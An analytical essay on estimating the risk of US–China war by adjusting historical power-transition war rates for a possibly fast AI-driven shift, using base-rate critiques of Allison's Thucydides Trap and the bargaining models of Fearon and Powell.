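# Adjusting Historical Power-Transition War Rates for the Speed of AI-Driven Shifts

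## War rates, bargaining and the question of speed

A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes a leading state in power. Political scientists study these periods because some ended in very large wars, and many analysts think the United States and China are in one now. Forecasters often use the share of past transitions that ended in war as a first estimate of the chance of war between the two countries.

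In most of those past cases, power shifted slowly as states industrialised, grew in population and built armies and fleets. Advanced AI might shift it much faster. The usual marker for such a change is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen. AI systems already help engineers build their successors. If that help becomes good enough, each generation speeds up work on the next, and one state could quickly gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Researchers call this an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues treat it only as a possibility and report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change much.

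A forecaster therefore has to use a war rate from slow power transitions to estimate the probability of war in one that may be fast. The natural adjustment is to multiply that rate by some factor, but the factor is hard to justify.

### From a record of wars to a yearly risk

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and it depends heavily on how a forecaster defines that class. The political scientist Graham Allison counted war in twelve of sixteen cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, a base rate of 75 percent. Statistical studies of war usually count in dyad-years, where one dyad-year is one pair of states observed for one year. A 40-year transition that ends in war is one war in one case by Allison's count but one war in 40 dyad-years, so the same history can look like near-certainty or a small annual risk.

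To compare such figures, a forecaster needs the hazard: the chance of war per year, given that war has not yet begun. Take a 75 percent chance of war over 40 years. That leaves a 25 percent chance of peace, and 40 years of peace require peace in every single year. If the hazard is constant, the yearly chance of peace multiplied by itself 40 times must come to 0.25. The number that does this is 0.25^(1/40), or about 0.966. The hazard is what remains:

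1 − 0.25^(1/40) ≈ 0.034, or about 3.4 percent a year.

A 75 percent chance of war over 40 years implies a yearly risk of about 3.4 percent, if that risk is constant. Dividing 75 by 40 gives 1.9 percent, which is too low because each year's risk applies only to pairs of states still at peace. At 1.9 percent a year, the chance of war within 40 years would be only 53 percent. At 3.4 percent, the chance is about 16 percent over five years, 29 percent over ten and 50 percent over twenty.

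The result is sensitive to the assumption that a transition lasts 40 years, and that length depends on a judgment about when the transition began and ended. The same 75 percent war rate implies a hazard of 6.7 percent a year over 20 years, or 1.7 percent a year over 80. Treating the hazard as constant is also a simplification. The risk of war is concentrated around crises, but a count of wars doesn't show when in each transition the risk was highest.

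Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, gives a reason to speak of a "rate" of war even though wars have particular causes. He argues that the conditions theorists have identified for war are necessary but not sufficient, so chance plays a part in whether a given dispute turns violent. Explaining one particular war is then like explaining why a coin came up heads, but a forecaster can still ask how likely disputes are to turn violent and whether a faster shift in power would make violence more likely.

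### Why war is a puzzle

Answering that last question requires an account of why states fight at all. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever settlement they reach at the end. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central problem in explaining war between states whose leaders think clearly about costs.

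In his illustration, two people have to divide $100. They can agree on a split and keep their shares, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth an average of $30 to each person ($50 minus the $20 cost). Any split that gives both more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because fighting destroys $40 that the two could have shared.

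Even when one player is stronger, there is still a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. If one player has a 90 percent chance of winning, a fight is worth $70 to that player and less than nothing to the other, so the stronger player can demand a bigger share. Fearon's result requires only modest assumptions. There must be some true probability that each side would win, the leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the thing in dispute must be divisible, if necessary with side payments. So neither an imbalance of power nor the mere fact that one state is growing can explain war between rational states.

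Fearon gives two convincing explanations for why bargaining can still fail. The first is that a state may have private information that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the 1904 war, Japan had a better army than most Russians believed, but nobody in St Petersburg would have believed Japan if it had said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. The second is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

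### A promise that nobody can enforce

The $100 example must cover more than one year to show a commitment problem. Suppose the same two people bargain over a new $100 each year for three years. They can fight once, in any year. A fight still costs each of them $20, and the winner takes that year's money and all the money from later years. This year each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but by next year one of them will have a 90 percent chance.

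Fighting now is worth $130 to each player, which is half of the $300 minus the $20 cost of fighting. Splitting the money evenly every year is worth $150 to each, so both would agree to it if someone could enforce the agreement, but nobody can. Next year the rising player will be able to claim all of the remaining $200, because the declining player will have only a 10 percent chance of winning a fight, which is worth nothing after the $20 cost. The declining player expects this, and the most the rising player can offer today is the first $100, which is less than the $130 from fighting. The declining player therefore fights now, even though both players would have preferred the even split.

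That is a preventive war, a war begun by a state that expects to be weaker later. It doesn't require malice or misunderstanding, and here both players know the odds and each other's motives. Fearon points out that the declining side can start such a war without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

If the odds instead fall by ten percentage points a year, the weaker player will still have a 40 percent chance next year, and a fight over the remaining $200 will be worth $60. With up to $100 on offer today, peace can be worth as much as $160, against $130 for fighting now, so the two can settle. The cost of fighting also matters, because even with the sudden drop to 10 percent, a fight that cost each player more than $50 would not be worth starting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) formally models how large,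 rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down. He finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over territory that confers military strength.

Europe in 1914 is the standard historical case. German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have gained by promising restraint there, but Fearon judges that such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. Forecasters should be similarly cautious with the historical rate, since fear of decline may account for only part of the danger in any past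 transition.

Several writers have applied the argument to AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise made today would have to hold after the United States had become far stronger, when penalties that look heavy now may look trivial. Its leaders and their intentions can also change. Patell and Guest consider steps that would make this use of AI difficult or impossible. Fearon describes a similar, older remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Patell and Guest also think reassurance becomes easier when rivals are unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance.

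A leading state may also have a motive to strike if it expects to lose its lead, because it too faces decline. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war over AGI unlikely, but they find it more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to stop a rival from gaining one.

### What an adjustment needs

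A numerical adjustment for speed needs a starting rate, an expected speed, and a rule that links speed to risk.

The starting rate is a hazard taken from a stated reference class over a stated period, such as the 3.4 percent a year calculated above. A figure of "75 percent" alone is not a starting rate, because it has no time period attached.

A power shift is a change in the probability that one state would win a war against another, and its speed is the size of that change divided by the time it takes. Economic output or computing capacity can grow very quickly without changing that probability much. Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons is dangerous to invade, however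 good the attacker's drones are, and he doubts that AGI would end the attacker's vulnerability to nuclear retaliation.

The relevant speed is also the speed leaders expect, because they start preventive wars based on forecasts. Patell and Guest warn that rivals may act on a threat they perceive even if the technology could never deliver it. Leaders can also underestimate the threat. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a leader who does that won't fear a power shift from it.

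The rule has to turn speed into a rate multiplier, the number by which a forecaster multiplies a historical hazard to allow for a faster or slower shift. Suppose AI compresses a 40-year transition into ten years. Two forecasters who start from the same historical record and expect the same speed could still choose different multipliers. One might leave the yearly hazard at 3.4 percent, which gives the shorter transition a 29 percent total chance of war. The other might keep the total at its 40-year level of 75 percent, reasoning that the two states have the same dispute to settle in less time, which raises the hazard to about 12.9 percent a year, nearly four times the historical figure.

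Researchers disagree even about whether a faster shift makes war more or less likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states misjudge one another, so a quicker and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that haste is itself dangerous, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. Their disagreement follows the two mechanisms in Fearon's article. Kreps is mostly worried about states lacking information during a period that faster arrival might shorten, while Brundage's warning about a failing deterrent involves the fear that a rival will become stronger. A rule for adjusting the war rate has to quantify how a change in speed affects each mechanism.

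## How often past power transitions ended in war

Published studies offer several possible starting rates for a US–China forecast. Researchers used different units and counted different events. Some counted only conflicts with at least a thousand deaths, while others counted any use of force.

### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 cases comes from a project he led at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre for international security. The project's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes each case, the earliest from the late fifteenth century. The file is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The cases that ended in war include England's challenge to the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century and Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914.

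The four peaceful cases are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the 1490s, the rise of the United States past Britain around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's rise past Britain and France since the 1990s. Spain and Portugal were short of money and feared the pope, who could excommunicate their kings, so they agreed to divide the New World by treaty. Britain gave way to the United States in territorial disputes and over the future Panama Canal because it faced threats closer to home and could find no allies in the western hemisphere.

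The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains how Allison's team selected its cases. The team began with broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and noted every case in which the historians described a contest between a major rising power and a major ruling one. It used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle differences between accounts. The contest could be over a region, such as continental Europe, or a domain, such as control of the seas. The team counted a conflict as a war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths a year, the threshold used by the Correlates of War project, a standard academic database. Six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in that database met the team's criteria. The team had no numerical test for a transition, because scholars do not agree on how to measure national power.

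Each case counts once, however many wars it contains. The four wars Britain and France fought between 1689 and 1763 are one case, as are the Ottoman–Habsburg wars from 1526 to 1699. But the Second World War counts as two cases, one for Germany and one for Japan, so the sixteen cases are not all independent.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, points out that 12 wars in 16 cases, taken at face value, would make a forecaster more than 95 percent confident that war is more likely than not. If war and peace were equally likely, 12 or more wars would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Hanania does not accept the conclusion because he thinks the way Allison's team chose its cases makes the test meaningless.

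### Disputes over the list

His first complaint is that the team never defined a transition precisely. A reader can't tell whether a 20 percent fall in the gap between two economies would qualify if it took ten years, or if it took fifty. He also finds the choice of cases inconsistent. The team includes Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, although Germany, Britain and France were allies throughout, but leaves out the United States taking over France's role in Indochina.

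Steve Chan (2019), in *Thucydides' Trap*, a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists more omissions. Allison's team included Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but left out Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. It counted Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France but not China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan in roughly the same years, or Japan's earlier overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. (Chan also says the Crimean War is missing, but it is the eighth case on the list.)

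These choices change the rate a great deal. Counting each of the seven peaceful overtakings that Chan names as a separate case would give 12 wars in 23 cases, or 52 percent. Adding the war of 1866 would make it 13 in 24. Hanania notes that only seven of the fourteen further candidate cases listed by the Belfer Center ended in war. Adding all fourteen to the original sixteen gives 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 percent. If war and peace were equally likely, 30 cases would produce at least 19 wars about 10 percent of the time. Hanania doesn't argue that all fourteen belong on the list, only that nobody can tell without clearer definitions. Allison's team meant the second list to include regional contests and lesser powers, so its cases may not be comparable with the original sixteen.

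Hanania's other main objection is that Allison's team selected states that were already challenging each other and then checked how often they fought. Hanania compares this to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how many end up in a fight, and using the result to predict what any two strong people would do. If China had grown rich as Japan did after 1945, without becoming more assertive militarily, it would not have been on the list. This is a serious objection to the claim that economic growth itself causes war. It matters less for a forecast about the United States and China, because they are already rivals and a rate taken from rivalries may be appropriate. The forecaster has to remember that this rate already includes the effect of rivalry.

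War can also cause a shift in power. Chan gives national unification as an example, and the case file contains evidence of this for Germany. The Prussian rise that alarmed France came partly from earlier wars. Prussia had a third of France's population in 1820 and almost four-fifths by 1870, largely because it annexed territory in the 1860s after beating Denmark and Austria.

Allison's team says the usual worries about a biased sample do not apply because it looked for every case since 1500 instead of taking a sample. That holds only if the team found every case, which cannot be checked because its rule for identifying cases does not include a measure of power.

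In an appendix that Hanania quotes, Allison agrees that his list of cases is too small to support general laws and says his purpose was to "explore a phenomenon". Hanania finds this hard to reconcile with an article in *The Atlantic* in which Allison wrote that, judging by the historical record, a US–China war was more likely than not. According to the publicity for *Destined for War*, Allison's 2017 book presenting the cases, war is also the most likely outcome when a rising power threatens a ruling one, though the aim is to prevent war, not predict it. A forecaster who uses 75 percent as a probability is drawing a stronger conclusion from the list than Allison says it supports.

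### Overtakings among the great powers

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski proposed in 1958 that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant state, which contradicted the common view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler tested the idea on the great powers, using national output to decide when one had overtaken another. They found that war followed five of ten overtakings, and that the leading contenders fought no major wars when no overtaking had occurred.

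The 50 percent rate is lower than Allison's 75 percent partly because output data include uneventful overtakings, which historians of great rivalries have less reason to write about. But it is based on only ten cases. Even if those were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 81 percent, which includes Allison's figure. War can also occur without an overtaking, as when Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, when China was far weaker.

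Allison's work is often lumped together with older research on power transitions, which annoys some of the researchers. In *Roundtable XII-2*, on Chan's later book, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) disagreed over which of the two approaches better survived his criticism. One reviewer, Tadeusz Kugler, complained that treating them as one lent credibility to a rebranding of nearly seventy years of research. Even a defender of the older approach, J. Patrick Rhamey, conceded that its researchers had not settled how to measure a state's dissatisfaction with the existing order. This matters for the base rate because the theory expects war from dissatisfied challengers, while the 50 percent figure covers all overtakings.

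### Every pair of states in every year

Fogg's MIT thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), was written partly to test whether faster shifts bring more wars. Fogg assembled about 572,000 dyad-years covering nearly every pair of states from 1821 to 2001, rather than hand-picking cases. He measured power with an index of six quantities, including population, iron and steel production, and military spending. He also scored each pair for "relevance", meaning how much the two states could pressure each other, based on the distance between them and the power of the larger one.

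He then picked out the dyad-years that looked most like power transitions. His broader definition takes pairs in the top 10 percent for both relevance and closeness in power. His narrower definition uses the top 5 percent.

- Across all dyad-years, war began in 616, or 0.11 percent.
- Under the broader definition, war began in 146 of 4,564 dyad-years, or 3.2 percent.
- Under the narrower definition, war began in 51 of 1,152 dyad-years, or 4.4 percent.

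The summary table in Fogg's thesis swaps the 3.2 and 4.4 percent figures. The text has them right, since 146 divided by 4,564 is 3.2 percent.

A bigger problem is that Fogg counted every use of force between two states as a war, including clashes that killed few people or nobody. His examples of power-transition wars include the United States and Russia in 1958 and Britain and Germany in 1899, though neither pair fought anything in those years that a historian would call a war. His yearly rate of 3.2 percent adds up to a 73 percent chance over 40 years. This is close to Allison's 75 percent only by coincidence, because Allison's figure refers to wars with at least 1,000 deaths a year and most of Fogg's cases were smaller. If, for illustration, one use of force in ten grew into a war of that size, Fogg's yearly rate would fall to about 0.3 percent. The thesis does not give the actual proportion.

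"Transition" also has an unusual meaning here. A pair of states qualifies if the two are close in power and able to threaten each other, whether or not either is overtaking the other. Burundi and Rwanda qualify, as do Honduras and Nicaragua. Some famous transitions are missing, such as Russia and Japan in 1904, because most Russians lived far from Japan, which made the two countries look less relevant to each other than they were. China and India are missing in 1962 because the index overstated China's usable strength, so the two never appeared close in power.

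Fogg notes that war was 29 times as common under the broader definition as in the average dyad-year, and 40 times as common under the narrower one. Much of that gap comes from the comparison group, which includes many pairs like Nicaragua and Madagascar that have neither the means nor any reason to fight. Relevance has a large effect on its own. Among the 1 percent of dyad-years with the highest relevance scores, war began in about 5 percent, whether or not the two states were close in power. The multiples of 29 and 40 therefore don't isolate the effect of a power transition.

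### Wars between great powers in general

One can also count all wars between great powers, whether or not they occurred during a power transition. Over the last few centuries there have been about two a century, which implies a risk of roughly 2 percent a year. If that risk had stayed constant, the chance of no such war in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 would be 0.98^77, or about 21 percent, so the long peace since the Second World War would be lucky but not astonishing. This calculation leaves out the Korean War, in which Chinese and American soldiers fought each other directly. If Korea counts as a great-power war, the peace began in 1953, and the chance of no such war from then to 2022 rises to about 25 percent.

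This 2 percent is the annual chance of a war between any great powers, while a US–China forecast concerns only one pair. Six great powers make fifteen pairs. If a typical great-power war set a third of those pairs against each other, the average pair would face a risk of about 0.7 percent a year. The United States and China are probably more likely to fight than the average pair, so 0.7 percent is more plausible as a low starting point than as a best estimate. Two percent is too high unless most of the world's risk of great-power war lies between those two countries.

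### The rates on one annual scale

Only Fogg's figures are already annual rates for pairs of states. Converting Allison's requires the length of each transition, which the case file does not give. It dates the wars but assigns the cases only to periods such as "mid-19th century". Germany's challenge to Britain lasted 43 years before war if it began with German unification in 1871, but only about twenty if it began with the naval programme of the 1890s. Hitler's Germany was at war with Britain and France six years after he took power. The peaceful cases also need an end date. Britain had accepted American supremacy in the western hemisphere by 1903, but the American economy did not overtake that of the whole British Empire until 1916.

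The table uses 40 years for every count of cases, to match the earlier example.

| Count | What counts as war | Frequency | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, original list | At least 1,000 deaths a year | 12 of 16 cases | 3.4% if a case lasts 40 years |
| Original list plus the candidates that Hanania counts | Armed conflict | 19 of 30 cases | 2.5% if a case lasts 40 years |
| *The War Ledger* | Major war after an overtaking | 5 of 10 cases | 1.7% if a case lasts 40 years |
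| All great powers | War between any of them | About 2 a century | About 2% for the whole group |
| Fogg, narrower definition | Any use of force | 51 of 1,152 dyad-years | 4.4% |
| Fogg, broader definition | Any use of force | 146 of 4,564 dyad-years | 3.2% |
| Fogg, all pairs | Any use of force | 616 of about 572,000 dyad-years | 0.11% |

Most of the yearly rates fall between about 2 and 4 percent, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The three counts of cases depend on the same assumed transition length and share several wars. Fogg's figures describe a much milder event, so averaging all the rates would mix border clashes with world wars.

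### Nuclear weapons and the older record

All twelve of Allison's wars began before any state had nuclear weapons. Critics of the 75 percent figure think this alone makes it a poor guide to the present. Chan asks what two states in a transition could now fight over that would be worth the destruction. Hanania reports that international relations theorists think nuclear weapons have made war between great powers unthinkable. Among the seven original and candidate cases from the second half of the twentieth century or later, he counts only one war. Over 40 years, one war in seven cases is about 0.4 percent a year, roughly a ninth of the rate from Allison's full list. Hanania's later essay, *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, adds that no war resulted when countries recently overtook others in economic output, as China did Japan and Russia.

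Organski and Kugler found that nuclear arsenals had made less difference than people usually assume. They concluded that the weapons had not changed the structure of power underlying international politics, and that states in nuclear confrontations had not behaved as deterrence theory predicts. They published in 1980, before the Cold War ended, so their evidence covers the first 35 years of the nuclear age. More recently, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found in *Only the Dead* no clear downward trend in the rate of armed conflict between states since 1800. But his data cover conflicts of all kinds, and wars between great powers are so rare that a decline in them might not show.

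The long peace is only moderate evidence for a lower rate of great-power war. Suppose the risk fell after 1945 from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The chance of 77 years without such a war would then be about 68 percent, compared with 21 percent if the risk had stayed at 2 percent. That makes the long peace about three times as likely under the lower rate, so a forecaster who initially considered the two rates equally likely should end up about 76 percent confident in the lower one. Counting the Korean War as a great-power war would weaken this evidence.

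Even if the risk did fall, nuclear weapons may not be the cause. Hanania lists other changes over the same centuries, including greater wealth, the growing political power of women, and satellites that let states see each other's forces. The cases can't separate these causes. Of the two post-1945 contests on Allison's original list, only the Cold War was between hostile nuclear powers. The other, Germany's rise past Britain and France, took place inside an alliance.

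Nuclear weapons may also have sharply lowered the rate of major war while leaving the rate for any use of force, such as Fogg's, largely unchanged. Nuclear-armed states still get into crises and sometimes shoot at each other, as India and Pakistan did in their small war of 1999, but they have good reason to stop before a clash grows. A forecaster interested in major war therefore has good grounds to start well below 3.4 percent a year. How far below depends on how much of the long peace is due to nuclear deterrence, and the reduction for deterrence holds only while leaders on both sides trust their arsenals to survive a first strike.

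## What bargaining theory says about fast and slow shifts

Powell's exact condition for when a shift in power makes bargaining fail is a natural source for a rule linking speed to risk. Whether a shift meets the condition depends on its speed, how much war would destroy, and how patient the two states are. The condition does not imply that doubling the speed of a shift doubles the risk.

### Powell's condition

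Two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, such as the revenue from a territory. Both value later benefits less than present ones, at a rate set by a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.95, a benefit due next year is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today. The whole stream is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 20 times one year's value when δ is 0.95.

Either state can stop bargaining and fight. War destroys a fraction d of the value in that year and every later one, and the winner takes the rest. If the rising state wins with probability p, fighting today is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to it and (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. Neither state will accept a peace worth less to it than fighting.

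Now suppose that the rising state's chance of winning will increase next year from p to p + Δ and then stay there. To avoid a war this year, it has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting. It can give up the whole of this year's value, which is 1. From next year on, it can credibly promise only what would be left after it had taken as much as it could get by fighting with its new strength. The most it can offer is therefore:

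1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)]

If this is less than (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), the declining state fights. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives a simpler test. Bargaining fails when:

(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d

The left side is the increase, from this year to next, in what the rising state can secure by fighting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could secure by fighting today. In this model, the surplus equals what a war would destroy.

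### A threshold for very patient states

If both states are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d. Solving for the cost of war gives:

d < Δ/(1 + Δ)

A shift of 40 percentage points, for example, leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent, of the disputed value. Since Δ is a change in a probability, it can't be larger than 1, so the limit on d can't exceed one half. If the two states start out evenly matched, the rising state's chance of winning can increase by at most 50 percentage points, so a war that would destroy more than a third of the value is never worth starting, however sudden the shift.

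That is a formal version of the argument that nuclear weapons prevent great-power war. If leaders expect a war to become nuclear, their d is probably far above one third. If they think they can keep it conventional and short, d could be low enough for a power shift to matter.

Under Powell's condition, states go to war when the shift in power exceeds a threshold. If fighting would destroy 10 percent of the value in dispute, the threshold for very patient states is 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points. Doubling a shift from five points to ten doesn't change the outcome, because the two states can still settle, and neither does doubling it from 20 to 40, because they would already fight. An increase from ten points to 12, however, takes them from certain peace to certain war. In practice, a forecaster doesn't know exactly how much a war would destroy, so the estimated probability of war rises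 gradually with the size of the shift. How steeply it rises depends on how much war costs vary across cases, which Powell's condition doesn't specify.

The threshold also depends on how a model represents the damage from war. Some models treat it as a single loss at the time of fighting. For very patient states, a single loss is negligible compared with an endless stream of benefits, so even a tiny sudden shift can cause a war. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that fighting permanently destroys a fraction of the benefits, in which case small shifts do not cause war. A forecaster who uses his threshold is therefore also assuming that war does lasting damage.

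A slow transition can also contain a fast shift in power. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its rival does. Each year the state keeps the peace, it gives its rival the chance to strike first, and Powell shows that this works like a sudden power shift of 2f. Bargaining between very patient states fails when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the cost of war. If d is 10 percent, bargaining fails when 2f is more than 11 percentage points, even if the two economies are growing at the same rate.

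### Adding the length of the shift

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, but it does not define how long a period is. To compare a 10-year transition with a 40-year one, a forecaster needs a version in calendar time. The forecaster can build one from what each state can guarantee itself.

The declining state can fight today, which secures it a share (1 − p)(1 − d) of the whole stream. The rising state can wait until the shift is complete, T years from now, and fight then. That secures it (p + Δ)(1 − d) of the stream from year T onwards. Seen from today, a stream that begins in T years is worth only δ^T as much as one that begins now, so the rising state's guarantee is δ^T(p + Δ)(1 − d), even if it receives nothing in the meantime. If the two guarantees add up to more than the whole, no division can satisfy both states and peace cannot last. This happens when:

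(1 − d)[1 − p + δ^T(p + Δ)] > 1

With T equal to one year, this is Powell's condition again.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, so p is 0.5. The rising state's chance of winning will increase by 40 points to 90 percent, war would destroy 10 percent of the value, and δ is 0.95. The declining state can secure 45 percent of the stream by fighting today. The rising state can secure 81 percent of what remains once its rise is complete, but the longer the rise takes, the less that share is worth today.

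| Years until the shift is complete | Declining state's guarantee | Rising state's guarantee, valued today | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

In the model, a shift that takes seven years makes lasting peace impossible. If the same shift takes eight years and proceeds evenly, the two states can settle, because the rising state has an extra year to compensate its rival before it becomes dominant. Speed matters because a state that rises slowly has more years of benefits to give away while it is still weak.

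If war would destroy 30 percent of the value, the sum is only 0.92 for a two-year shift and 0.98 for an overnight one, so no speed is enough to cause a war. If war would destroy less, a fast shift in this example can cause a war that a slower one would not. With the other numbers unchanged, a two-year shift leads to war if fighting would destroy less than about 24 percent of the value, while a ten-year shift does so only if it would destroy less than about 4 percent.

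The calculation assumes that the rising state can pay its rival only out of the current year's benefits, but real states can borrow. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, find that access to capital markets makes peace more likely, because a rising state can borrow against its future and pay its rival now. Preventive war remains possible, since loans cost more when interest rates are high or lenders fear a default. Easy credit should weaken the link between the speed of a shift and the risk of war by reducing the shortage of early benefits that makes fast shifts dangerous.

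### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Powell emphasises large, rapid shifts, but Krainin (2015) derives a sufficient condition for preventive war which implies that a relatively slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough. The condition also implies that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Krainin presents these results as a link between bargaining models and the older research on power transitions, which studied changes over decades. Both results are consistent with the duration condition above.

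Slow shifts can be dangerous when the declining state is patient. If δ is 0.95, a benefit due in 20 years is worth 36 percent of the same benefit today, but if δ is 0.99 it is worth 82 percent. A patient declining state minds a distant loss almost as much as an immediate one. A few years of generous concessions also mean less to it, because it weighs them against a long future of weakness. As δ approaches 1, δ^T approaches 1 for any fixed T, and the duration condition reverts to Δ(1 − d) > d, which depends on the total size of the shift but not on the length of the transition.

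The next table gives the longest transition, in whole years, for which the duration condition rules out lasting peace, again assuming a rise from 50 to 90 percent.

| Cost of war | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 9 | 24 | 48 |
| 10% | 3 | 7 | 19 | 38 |
| 20% | 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 30% | None | None | None | None |

The effect of compressing a 40-year transition into ten years depends heavily on how patient the states are. Suppose war would destroy 10 percent of the value and power shifts evenly. If δ is 0.95, the states can settle at either speed. If it is 0.98, they can settle over 40 years but not over ten. If it is 0.995, they can't settle at either speed, because the sum of guarantees is 1.11 even for the 40-year transition. The compression matters only in the middle case, and nobody can observe which case describes the leaders of the United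 States and China. A leader who expects to leave office in four years may discount the 2040s heavily, while a party that expects to rule for generations may hardly discount them.

A declining state has reason to delay war when its odds of winning will not start to fall for years. Suppose two evenly matched states expect no change in their odds for ten years, after which a new technology will raise one side's chance of winning to 90 percent over two years. The cost of war is still 10 percent and δ is still 0.95. The shift will be complete in 12 years, so the sum of guarantees today is 0.89 and there appears to be no problem. Five years later, the sum has risen to 1.02. Even then, the declining state has no reason to hurry, because its odds are still even and it collects its share of the benefits while it waits, so it fights just before the odds begin to move.

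A forecaster who applied the duration condition only at the start would miss this war. The forecaster also has to check the condition from each later year, using the odds and the time remaining at that point. The risk in this example is close to zero for a decade and then rises sharply, so assuming a constant hazard can be misleading. A quiet decade is no evidence that the danger has passed, and a long transition whose power shift comes in one late burst can be as dangerous as a short one.

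Powell describes a separate danger that long rivalries can create even without a shift in power. Deterring an attack costs money every year, and if the rivalry could last indefinitely, a state may decide that one war to eliminate the threat would be cheaper. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of permanently maintaining a sufficient deterrent could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A quicker transition could reduce this danger if it ended the rivalry sooner.

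### If states can bargain over power itself

In the models discussed so far, states can divide benefits but cannot change the power shift. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength now, as in the remedy Fearon described.

Chadefaux starts with a two-period version of the standard model, in which war occurs if the rising state gains enough strength between the periods. Even if the states are very patient, the rising state's chance of winning must more than double, which is impossible if the two begin evenly matched. In Powell's model the states face an endless future, so one period of generous concessions makes up for less of the declining state's loss. The size of shift that leads to war therefore depends on how far ahead the states look, even before Chadefaux changes what they can negotiate over.

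Chadefaux then lets the states divide military resources as well as territory. Each state's share of the resources determines its chance of winning next period. War never happens in this version, however large or rapid the expected shift, because the rising state can always hand over enough resources to make its promises believable. If these assumptions held for the United States and China, the correct rate multiplier for preventive war would be 1 at any speed of shift.

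States have sometimes made such bargains. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that in many more cases like Choiseul's, a state quietly chose not to build something because it expected a rival to react. Those shifts never happened, so they don't appear in any list of power transitions. The shifts that do appear may be the ones states couldn't or wouldn't bargain away. If so, a war rate calculated from them would be too high for power shifts in general.

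Chadefaux also explains how such bargaining can fail:

- **Some sources of power can't be handed over.** A state can scrap a ship, but it can't surrender its knowledge, training or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it appears to, because such strengths are of little use without material ones, which states can trade.
- **Some come only in large units.** A state's first nuclear weapon changes its position all at once. The choice may be between giving up too little to satisfy the rival and giving up so much that the rising state itself becomes vulnerable.
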